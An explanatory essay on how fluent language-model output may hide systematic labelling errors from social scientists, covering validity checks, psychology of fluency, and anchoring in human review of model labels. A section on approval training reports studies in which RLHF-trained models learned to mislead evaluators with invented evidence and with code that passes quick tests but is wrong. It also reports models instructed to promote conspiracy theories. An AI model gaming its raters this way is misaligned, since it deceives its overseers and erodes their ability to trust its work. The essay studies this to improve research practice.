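# Whether Fluent Language Model Output Hides Systematic Errors from Researchers, and How Validity Checks Reveal Them

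## What does it mean for fluent output to hide an error from a researcher?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and produce new text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Since about 2023, social scientists have used them for annotation, which means labelling each text in a collection, for example as "hostile" or "not hostile", and then analysing the labels as data. Research assistants and paid online workers used to do most of this labelling by hand. Researchers now also use LLMs to code interviews, grade answers and score politicians' ideology, and they use the resulting numbers in regressions and published findings.

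Some methodologists worry that tidy, well-worded output may keep a researcher from noticing that its errors tend in the same direction. Such errors matter a good deal if researchers miss them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a large replication study, found that labels from models led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31 to 50% of cases.

Early results gave researchers decent reasons to use language models for labelling text. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT, research assistants and crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the same written instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. Measured against the research assistants' labels, ChatGPT beat the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average. It cost about a third of a cent per label, roughly a thirtieth of the crowd workers'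 price. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) collected other favourable early results, including one in which GPT-4 outperformed human annotators on political tweets. Those models are long out of date, but researchers' use of generative AI has grown. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) counted 10 papers using it at the American Political Science Association's 2023 meeting and more than 100 a year later.

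### From a concept to a column of labels

Suppose a political scientist has 10,000 posts by politicians and wants to know how many are hostile. Hostility is the construct, the concept that the labels should measure. The political scientist needs a codebook, the written rules that define each label and when it applies. These rules should cover whether sarcasm counts as hostile, whether an attack on a policy counts or only an attack on a person, and whether a post counts if it quotes someone else's insult to condemn it.

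The researcher then turns the codebook into a prompt, and much of the codebook can be lost in this step. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading social science journals. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept with a single word or short phrase and did not define it. One prompt asked whether a post was offensive and requested a 1 or a 0, leaving the model to interpret "offensive". Patterns in the training data then determine what the word covers, and the researcher may never learn how.

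The researcher then chooses a model and its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each reply. The model processes the posts one by one, and the researcher has to extract a usable value from each reply. Extraction involves decisions, especially when a model refuses to answer, but only four of the 27 papers described how they did it. Desai and colleagues describe one team that discarded texts that had triggered a content filter and another that re-ran the model until it returned a number. If the posts that set off refusals are the most hostile, dropping them lowers the measured level of hostility before any analysis starts.

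The researcher then analyzes the remaining column of labels. They use it to calculate the downstream estimate, the quantity the study reports, such as the share of hostile posts or the difference between two groups. At this stage, they can easily go weeks without reading a post.

### Fluency in a one-word answer

Output is fluent when it is clearly worded, confident in tone, correctly formatted and apparently complete, whether or not its content is right. Annotation output can be fluent in this sense even when each answer is a single word, such as "hostile". Every row holds a permitted label, no cell is empty, and the model may add a confidence score or a sentence of explanation if the prompt requests one.

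Software can now guarantee the format of a model's reply. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the method, constrained decoding. A model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the required format (the schema) allows and lowers the probability of all the others to effectively zero. If the schema permits only "hostile" and "not hostile", no other label can appear. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, says developers need not worry about missing fields or invalid label values. The 2024 announcement warns, however, that the values inside a valid reply may still be wrong.

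Requiring a model to answer in a strict schema probably removes a warning sign. A model that can write freely might respond to an ambiguous post with a ramble or a request for context, which the researcher would have to look at. With the schema, the model labels the same post "not hostile", in the same format it uses for easy cases.

Several benchmarks measure the gap between valid format and correct content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract facts from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. Nearly all replies fitted the schema, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right on text. (The scoring is strict, so "United States" in place of "American" counts as wrong.) One model returned "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", an error that no format check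 could catch. Small models can be far worse. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of models that take customers' orders, Gemma-2-2B formatted every order correctly but got only 2% of them right. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends reporting format validity and correctness separately.

Singh and colleagues claim that invented content is harder to detect in a structured field than in free text because it looks structurally correct. This is plausible, but their metrics evaluate models, and testing the claim would require measuring how often readers detect invented content in each format.

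Confidence scores and written reasons look more informative than a bare label. A confidence of 0.95 is meaningful only if about 95% of the labels with that score are correct, and Desai and colleagues list poor calibration among the known weaknesses of these models. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, give an example of a misleading written reason. A model read ten conversations in which students set themselves study goals, and scored each goal's specificity from 0 to 2. Seven of the ten scores were one point higher than the expert's, and the other three matched. The model's explanation for one of the seven called the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", which could pass for a competent teacher's comment. But the task was to score specificity alone, and a goal can be measurable or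 actionable without being specific.

The same explanation became useful when compared with the expert's score, because it pointed to the confusion behind the error. Fang and colleagues revised the prompt over several rounds, and agreement with the expert rose from 0.222 to 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ten conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, but they illustrate how an explanation that reassures a researcher when read alone can help explain an error when compared with a human label.

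### Three claims that need separate tests

The idea that fluent output hides errors from researchers combines three claims:

1. Models make systematic errors when they label texts.
2. Polished output makes people less likely to notice those errors.
3. Researchers check the labels too little as a result.

To test whether errors are systematic, researchers must compare the model's labels with reference labels, which are human labels used as the standard, though they may contain errors too. To test the effect of polish, they need an experiment in which people see the same error in better and worse presentation. Counting the checks in published studies is a start on testing the claim about checking, but it does not show that polish causes researchers to skip checks. They might skip them because human labels cost money or because reviewers do not ask for them, and an ugly table might get no more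 scrutiny than a neat one.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, models might make systematic errors that every competent researcher catches, or fluent output might make people less careful even though its errors are scattered and mostly harmless.

People who work with these models report the effect. Argyle and colleagues write that models present their outputs "so naturally and confidently that it's all too easy to forget" to validate them. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, recommends asking a model to justify its label whenever it disagrees with the human coders, but cautions that coders in several projects risked being swayed by the justifications. These observations come from experience, and they are a good reason to run the experiments.

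### Random, systematic and differential error

Random error has no pattern. A model scores some posts a little too high and others a little too low, and over thousands of posts the average comes out about right. Systematic error goes in one direction or affects one kind of text, so more data does not average it out. The seven inflated scores in the study-goal example are errors of this kind.

Random error can still distort a result, and whether any error matters depends on what the study estimates. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, where the true slope between goal specificity and student performance was 0.50, random error in the specificity scores cut the estimated slope to 0.29. Adding one point to every score left the estimate at 0.49, the same as with no error, but would have made the average specificity one point too high.

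Whether an error is systematic also depends on what the researcher varies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that the error from the choice of prompt or model does not shrink as the number of texts grows. This error may look random across all the prompts a researcher might have written, but in a study that uses only one prompt, every label shares it.

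Differential error is systematic error whose rate differs between the groups a study compares. If a model labeled civil posts as uncivil more often for one party than for another, part of the apparent difference between the parties would come from the model's errors.

Researchers can easily mistake consistency for freedom from such errors. A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same answer, and valid to the degree that it captures the construct. Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT, at a low temperature, gave the same answer on repeated runs for about 97% of texts, while trained annotators agreed with one another on 79%. Yet ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% on the four tasks that involved judging whether a text was relevant to a topic.

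A more recent model shows a wider gap. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation, from respondents who had also answered survey questions about their concerns. A model scored each submission five times, and the correlations between runs were above 0.99. The correlations between the model's scores and the survey answers were only 0.03 to 0.18. Not all of that gap is model error, since organisations may say one thing in a public submission and another in a survey. Business associations, for instance, voiced more concern in public. But a researcher who had only the five matching runs could not have known that the scores were a poor stand-in for the survey answers. Repeating a run is easy, but it does not reveal a systematic error, because the same error recurs each time.

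### Scoring the model on 10,000 posts

In the earlier example of the politicians' posts, we can suppose that every post's true label is known. In a real project, people would label only a validation sample, a subset that the researcher selects by a known rule. Of the 10,000 posts, 2,000 are truly hostile. The model correctly flags 1,800 of these and wrongly flags 800 others.

| | Model: "hostile" | Model: "not hostile" | Total |
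|---|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Truly not hostile | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here (1,800 + 7,200) / 10,000, or 90%. A program that marked every post "not hostile" would still reach 80% without finding any hostile ones. The rarer a label is, the more accuracy can overstate how well a program finds it. This is one reason methodologists prefer chance-corrected agreement, which subtracts the agreement expected from guessing based on the label frequencies.

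Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag: 1,800 / 2,600, or 69%. Nearly a third of the posts in the "hostile" pile do not belong there. Recall is the share of truly hostile posts that the model finds: 1,800 / 2,000, or 90%. F1 combines precision and recall in a kind of average (the harmonic mean) that stays closer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.69 × 0.90) / (0.69 + 0.90) = 0.78

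A researcher who just counted the labels would report that 26% of the posts are hostile, when the true figure is 20%. Labeling ten times as many posts would give 26% again. The model mislabels the same share of hostile and non-hostile posts, 10%, but there are four times as many non-hostile posts, so more posts are wrongly labeled hostile than wrongly labeled non-hostile.

A researcher could not tell from F1 alone whether the model overestimates or underestimates the hostile share. A model with the precision and recall values swapped, at 90% precision and 69% recall, would also score 0.78, but it would put the hostile share at about 15%.

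Checking the total against a known figure can also miss errors. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label tweets for hate speech. One model, Zephyr, labeled 43.0% of the tweets hateful, the same share as in the reference labels. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the two sets of errors happened to cancel out.

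## Do people miss more errors when the text is well written?

Over decades of research, psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement truer when it is easier to take in. They call this ease processing fluency. Most of the more recent experiments on language model output vary something else, such as tone or the presence of an explanation. These experiments show fairly convincingly that people accept wrong answers from models, but the evidence that good writing is the reason is much weaker.

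### Ease of reading and judged truth

The research began with studies of repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, asked students to rate the truth of plausible trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements that appeared in every session but not for new ones. In *The Truth About the Truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies of this kind. On average, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by the conventions of psychology.

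The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and that readers take this ease as a sign of truth without noticing its source. If so, anything else that makes a statement easier to process should also make it seem more true. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true at about the chance rate.

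McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) tested something closer to the worry about model prose in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* by changing the wording of sayings while keeping their meaning. People rated rhyming sayings such as "Woes unite foes" as more accurate than non-rhyming versions such as "Woes unite enemies". The difference disappeared when the experimenters told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content, so a simple warning can sometimes remove the effect.

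Readers can also learn to distrust text that is easy to read. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach trained people on statements where the easy-to-read ones were usually false, and they became more likely to judge new easy-to-read statements false. Learning this required feedback about which statements were true. A researcher with 10,000 unchecked labels gets no such feedback, and so has little chance to learn the same distrust.

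A related claim, that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully, has not held up. In *Overcoming Intuition*, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 students three arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Students who read the puzzles in a hard-to-read font solved more of them. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number solved. This result does not undermine the findings on judged truth, which concern belief rather than careful reasoning. But it gives researchers little reason to expect that they would catch more errors if a model's output were harder to read.

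### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, an early study of tone in model output, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models respond either authoritatively or hesitantly. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, and the researchers marked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors overall, more so when responses were assertive and less so when they were hesitant.

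The models wrote a new response for each tone, so the content varied as well. The hesitant responses tended to be shorter, and by the researchers' own count they contained fewer factual errors than responses written without instructions about style. Yet the crowdworkers reported more errors in them. Differences in content can hardly explain this, since they should have led to fewer reported errors, so tone probably did influence the crowdworkers. The main weakness is that the researchers who designed the experiment also counted the errors, and they acknowledge that their count is not strictly unbiased.

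Hosking and colleagues also varied the complexity of the language, which is closer to processing fluency than tone is. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in simple responses as in complex ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex responses, which implies that the crowdworkers undercounted errors more in the simple ones. A processing fluency effect would produce this pattern, but the responses again differed in content as well.

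In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) kept the content of AI answers fixed and changed only how they opened. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In one condition, half of the answers opened with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" instead of a plain "Yes" or "No". Agreement with the system fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, and people's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but", had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

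This is good evidence that expressed confidence matters, but both versions were equally well written, so we can learn little from it about the effect of clear prose. The hedges also appeared at random on both right and wrong answers, and they raised overall accuracy partly because so many of the answers were wrong. People who saw first-person hedges got 52.0% of questions right when the system was wrong and hedged, compared with 43.6% when it was wrong and did not hedge. When the system was right, hedging lowered their accuracy slightly, from 92.2% to 89.2%. People who never saw the system's answers, and mostly searched the internet themselves, had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.2%.

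### Bad grammar, bad facts and a friendly style

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared how heavily readers penalise factual errors and language errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several ways, including correctly, with major factual errors, and in the ungrammatical English of an intermediate learner. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Crowdworkers and a separate group of 20 better-educated annotators chose between pairs of answers. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a match.

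| Answer, about 100 words long | Crowdworkers' rating | Better-educated annotators' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 |

The crowdworkers rated answers with major factual errors and answers with bad grammar almost equally. The 10-point gap means that they would prefer the factually wrong answer about 51% of the time. The better-educated annotators would prefer the ungrammatical but correct answer about 78% of the time. Asking the crowdworkers about accuracy separately did not help much. They rated short answers with major factual errors at 955 for accuracy and short correct answers at 963.

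This result does not show that polish hides errors, because no answer combined factual errors with bad grammar. Wu and Aji therefore could not compare how often readers caught the same false claim in good and bad English. They measured how much each kind of fault counts against an answer. A reader may notice the coffee advice and still prefer the answer because it is pleasant to read, or may have paid little attention to either answer.

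More recently, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose answers were wrong half the time. Half of the participants saw neutral answers, and the others saw the same content in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. All participants could search the web.

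When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (p = 0.030), but it did not significantly change how often they got those questions right (p = 0.347). Both results can hold because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. A p-value of 0.030 is modest evidence in a study that tested many relationships. The warm answers were also longer, so warmth alone may not explain the effect, and a result about friendly writing may not apply to clear writing.

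Style may matter less than people's habits. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a website other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 did so for none. People who generally trusted chatbots more were also more likely to agree with wrong answers, which would be true whether or not the answers were well written.

### Explanations make wrong answers more acceptable

Much of the evidence that critics of fluent output cite is about explanations. In an early study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five conditions, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some had no help, some read Wikipedia passages, and some read a short explanation by GPT-3.5 that said whether the claim was true.

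| | No help | Wikipedia passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims the model got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims the model got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

On average, the explanations worked as well as the passages, and people needed about one minute per claim with them instead of two and a half. But on claims where the model was wrong, people given explanations did worse than chance. Many said that the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages. However, Si and colleagues varied the kind of help, not the quality of the prose. The explanations also contained a verdict, which people may have copied.

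*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people. A fictional model called Theta answered difficult factual questions, half of them wrongly. Some answers were a single sentence, others included a paragraph of explanation, and some of each kind had links to sources.

People agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers that had neither an explanation nor sources, and with 82.8% when there was an explanation. The difference is small, partly because agreement was already so high. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so some participants would have given the same wrong answer unaided. Explanations had a much larger effect on whether participants wanted to ask a follow-up question. They wanted to 65.3% of the time after a bare wrong answer, but only 27.6% of the time when it came with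 an explanation. This might worry researchers, since follow-up questions are one way to find errors.

Explanations add length and information as well as fluent prose, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of the answers whose explanations were consistent.

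This result is perhaps the closest of these to the idea that smooth output hides errors, because contradictions in the text seem to have put some readers on guard. But the contradictions occurred naturally on three questions instead of being randomly assigned, and those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. A contradiction is also real evidence that something in the content is wrong, whereas clumsy wording is not.

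Links to sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers, to 68.2% when there was no explanation, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. With both links and an explanation, agreement was back up to 76.9%.

### Search tools and medical advice

People also rely on wrong output when making practical decisions, even if they can search further. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people to choose one car from each pair based on cargo space relative to length. They used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. In the final task, the model tended to report the wrong cargo space for one car, giving the figure with the seats up instead of down. There, 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, against 47% of those using the model. Yet the two groups rated their tools as equally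 reliable.

Fluency is only one possible explanation, because the tools differed in many other ways. Ordinary search shows several sources, which may disagree, while the model gave one answer with the calculation already done. Of the 51 people who used the model, 30 asked a single question on the final task, and 23 of those 30 got a wrong answer and accepted it. The 11 people who broke the problem into four or more questions all got accurate replies and chose correctly.

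The second experiment, with 120 people, changed only the colouring of the numbers in the replies. With no colouring, 26% of people got the difficult task right. When numbers that the model had generated with low probability appeared in red, 53% did, and when high-probability numbers also appeared in green, 58% did. The prose was equally fluent in every condition, so fluent text does not stop people from finding errors if something shows them where to look. The researchers had arranged the task so that wrong numbers usually had low probability, and a signal this helpful may be hard to get in real use.

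Training and expertise do not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The drop was probably larger on the flawed cases, since the 73.3% average includes three cases without planted errors.

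A summary in NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and describes the danger as a "fluency trap". The trial did not test whether fluency was the cause, because the two groups received different content and neither received the same errors in clumsy prose. The physicians may have followed the advice because it read well, because they trusted GPT-4o, or because they had only 75 minutes for six cases.

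### Training on human approval

If people tend to approve of confident, well-presented answers, developers may be training models to exploit that tendency. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This process rewards answers that wrongly impress the raters and does not penalize errors they miss.

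Hosking and colleagues modelled the overall quality scores that crowdworkers gave to responses, and found that refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors counted for much less. More assertive responses also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. The researchers rightly call this evidence preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways.

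Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, comparing models before and after RLHF. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a working program. After RLHF, more people judged the models' output correct, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong output rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

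Approval training can make errors harder to catch without making the output any better written. On the reading task, the models learned to invent or select evidence and to build consistent arguments for wrong answers. On the programming task, their code became harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to run. This kind of training can teach a model to get past whichever checks its raters use, and a rater with a few minutes will mostly use quick ones.

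In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used instructions instead of training. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model promoting the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one arguing against it. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in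 belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of the false arguments.

These two studies make it plausible that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But they involve models that someone trained or told to persuade. For a model that picks up persuasive habits by accident, the before-and-after comparison by Wen and colleagues is more relevant evidence.

### Would researchers do better than these readers?

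Researchers have some advantages over the people in these experiments. Most participants were modestly paid online workers answering questions about subjects they knew little about. A political scientist who codes posts for hostility has usually written the codebook and can read the posts. Kim and colleagues (2025) cite psychological research in which superficial cues influence people more when they are short of time and knowledge. Consistent with this, the better-educated annotators in Wu and Aji's experiment penalised factual errors far more than the crowdworkers did.

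Knowledge helps only up to a point, however. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer. The physicians in the 2025 trial had both medical knowledge and training in AI. Researchers may also lose their advantage in time when they have thousands of labels to look at. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues report in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) that people who evaluated model responses over three rounds relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Their study was exploratory and did not vary fluency, so it gives only weak evidence of what fatigue might do.

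The larger problem is that annotation is a different task. Nearly all of these experiments tested whether a person would accept an individual answer, usually a factual one. One-word labels contain no prose, so only their tidy format or the model's reputation can reassure the researcher. The high agreement with Theta's bare answers suggests that people can accept wrong output without much persuasive prose. The findings probably apply better when the model gives written reasons for its labels, because these are more like the explanations in the experiments. Studies in which people review a model's suggested labels are also closer to the researcher's work.

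None of these experiments tested whether people notice a systematic error either. A reader could catch half of the wrong labels one at a time and still not realise that most of them err towards "hostile", or that they fall mainly on one party's posts. To test whether fluency hides such a pattern, an experimenter could give one group of researchers a clean table of labels with well-written reasons, and another group the same labels and reasons in clumsy prose with uneven formatting, then count how many in each group noticed the pattern and how many asked for human labels before using the data.

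## Does having people review a model's labels catch its mistakes?

Many projects have people review a model's labels and correct the wrong ones. Reviewers do catch errors, especially obvious ones. But in comparisons with labelling from scratch, people who see the model's labels tend to produce labels much closer to the model's. The corrected labels can therefore retain some of the model's errors, and a researcher who grades the model against them will then overrate it.

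### Approving a label and choosing one

In psychology, anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, explain how this can happen in annotation. When annotators see a suggested label, they first decide whether it is right, and consider the other labels only if it seems wrong.

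Suppose a politician's post contains a sarcastic remark that one careful reader would call hostile and another would not. Someone labelling the post from scratch has to weigh both labels. A reviewer only has to decide whether the model's label is defensible, and either label would be defensible here. If the model tends to label ambiguous posts "hostile", reviewers will probably accept most of those labels, leaving the bias in the reviewed data.

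Survey researchers met this problem long before language models, when one person checked another's coding of survey answers with the original codes in view. They call this dependent verification. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) applied survey researchers' ideas to AI suggestions in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

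People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for which emissions count. This is a problem for anyone relying on review to find systematic errors in a construct like hostility, because a model that works from the wrong definition makes conceptual errors like these.

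Anchoring may not be the main reason for the low figure. Nobody did the task without suggestions, and the conceptual cases may simply have been hard. On one table, the suggested number was correct but looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people accepted it, so the errors there came from rejecting the suggestion rather than from trusting it too much.

The experiment also tested some ways to reduce missed errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers made no real difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions to make people more wary. Requiring people to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer suggestions, whether correct or incorrect. Workers who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

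### Labels that move towards the model

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included a group that worked without a model's suggestions. The preregistered experiment had 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of them labelled excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the pandemic. The codebook had 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", and several could apply to one excerpt. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

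The control group saw only the excerpt and the codebook's labels. The other groups also saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms:

- a line of text headed "Suggested tags"
- the same line, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- labels already highlighted in the form that people filled in

People in all three groups could ignore the suggestions. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the people also applied, under stricter and looser rules for how many of the five had to agree.

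| People who had to agree | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold of three, the overlap at least doubled regardless of how the suggestions appeared. Telling people that the labels came from AI cannot have protected them much, since the overlap was above 80% in that group too. Suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, raised the overlap to 65%.

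People spent longer on each excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds) than without them (about 54 seconds), though some of the extra time may have gone to a question asking them to rate the suggestions. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better or worse on the questions that tested understanding. Overall, people failed those questions 11.6% of the time. The researchers had built the questions from excerpts on which nearly everyone agreed, so the questions could detect inattention but would probably miss people anchoring on the suggestions when an excerpt was ambiguous.

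The suggestions changed what a researcher would have concluded about the conversations. Without them, "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 of the 200 excerpts and was the least common personal motive for vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions in plain text, it applied to 19 and tied for second most common.

We cannot tell from this experiment whether 4 or 19 is closer to the truth, because the crowdworkers often disagreed with one another and there was no independent set of correct labels. With 20 labels to keep in mind, people working alone may have overlooked some that GPT-4 identified. The experiment is strong evidence that suggestions move people's labels towards the model's, but it does not show that the labels got worse.

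### Why the model's score rises

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 as a researcher would, using the crowd's majority labels as the reference. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79.

The models' labels were identical in both calculations, and only the reference labels had changed. This grading is circular because the researcher grades the model against answers it helped produce. GPT-4's F1 for the label "health education and support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76. A researcher who saw only the second figure would have little reason to suspect that GPT-4 and the unassisted crowd applied the label very differently.

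The earlier example of 10,000 politicians' posts shows how large the effect can be. The model there flagged 2,600 posts as hostile, 800 of them wrongly, and missed 200 of the 2,000 that were truly hostile. Its true F1 was 0.78. Now suppose that reviewers correct half of its mistakes and never spoil a correct label. They leave 400 of the wrong flags in place and rescue 100 of the missed posts, so their reference labels contain 1,800 + 400 + 100 = 2,300 hostile posts. The model agrees with them on 2,200 of these:

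F1 = 2 × 2,200 / (2,600 + 2,300) = 0.90

The reviewers made the labels more accurate, bringing the hostile share down from the model's 26% to 23%, closer to the true 20%. But scoring the model against the reviewed labels makes it look much better than it is, and the fewer mistakes the reviewers correct, the better it looks. If they approved every label without reading a post, the model's F1 would be a perfect 1.

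Reviewers who see the same suggested label will tend to agree with one another because of it, so their agreement doesn't show that the label is correct. Double-coding is a meaningful check only if the coders work without seeing the model's suggestions.

### Can experts resist the suggestions?

Crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence by suggested labels. Beck, Lee and colleagues cite several older studies in which expert annotators showed no measurable bias towards suggested labels on tasks such as tagging parts of speech and marking up medical text. But Beck, Eckman and colleagues cite the same part-of-speech study as evidence that the errors left after people review suggestions are more systematic than those people make alone.

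Experts did move towards the model's suggestions in a small study of a more interpretive task. For *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) recruited four policy experts to analyse long interviews about AI policy in India. Two drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's suggested list to consult, and two worked without it. The pair with suggestions ended up with 12 topics and the other pair with 27. The first pair mostly merged or removed the model's topics and seldom added their own.

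All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed. One of these was "policing and surveillance", which the experts firmly defended even though it took up little of the interviews. Review is poorly suited to finding such omissions, because when a topic is missing, the reviewer has no label to reject.

The experts then assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs of four new interviews, each working on one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. One expert's agreement was 29.0% without suggestions and 84.4% with them, although on different interviews. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts read faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Four experts and four interviews are too few to make the exact figures reliable, but on every interview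 the expert with suggestions agreed with GPT-4 more than the expert without them.

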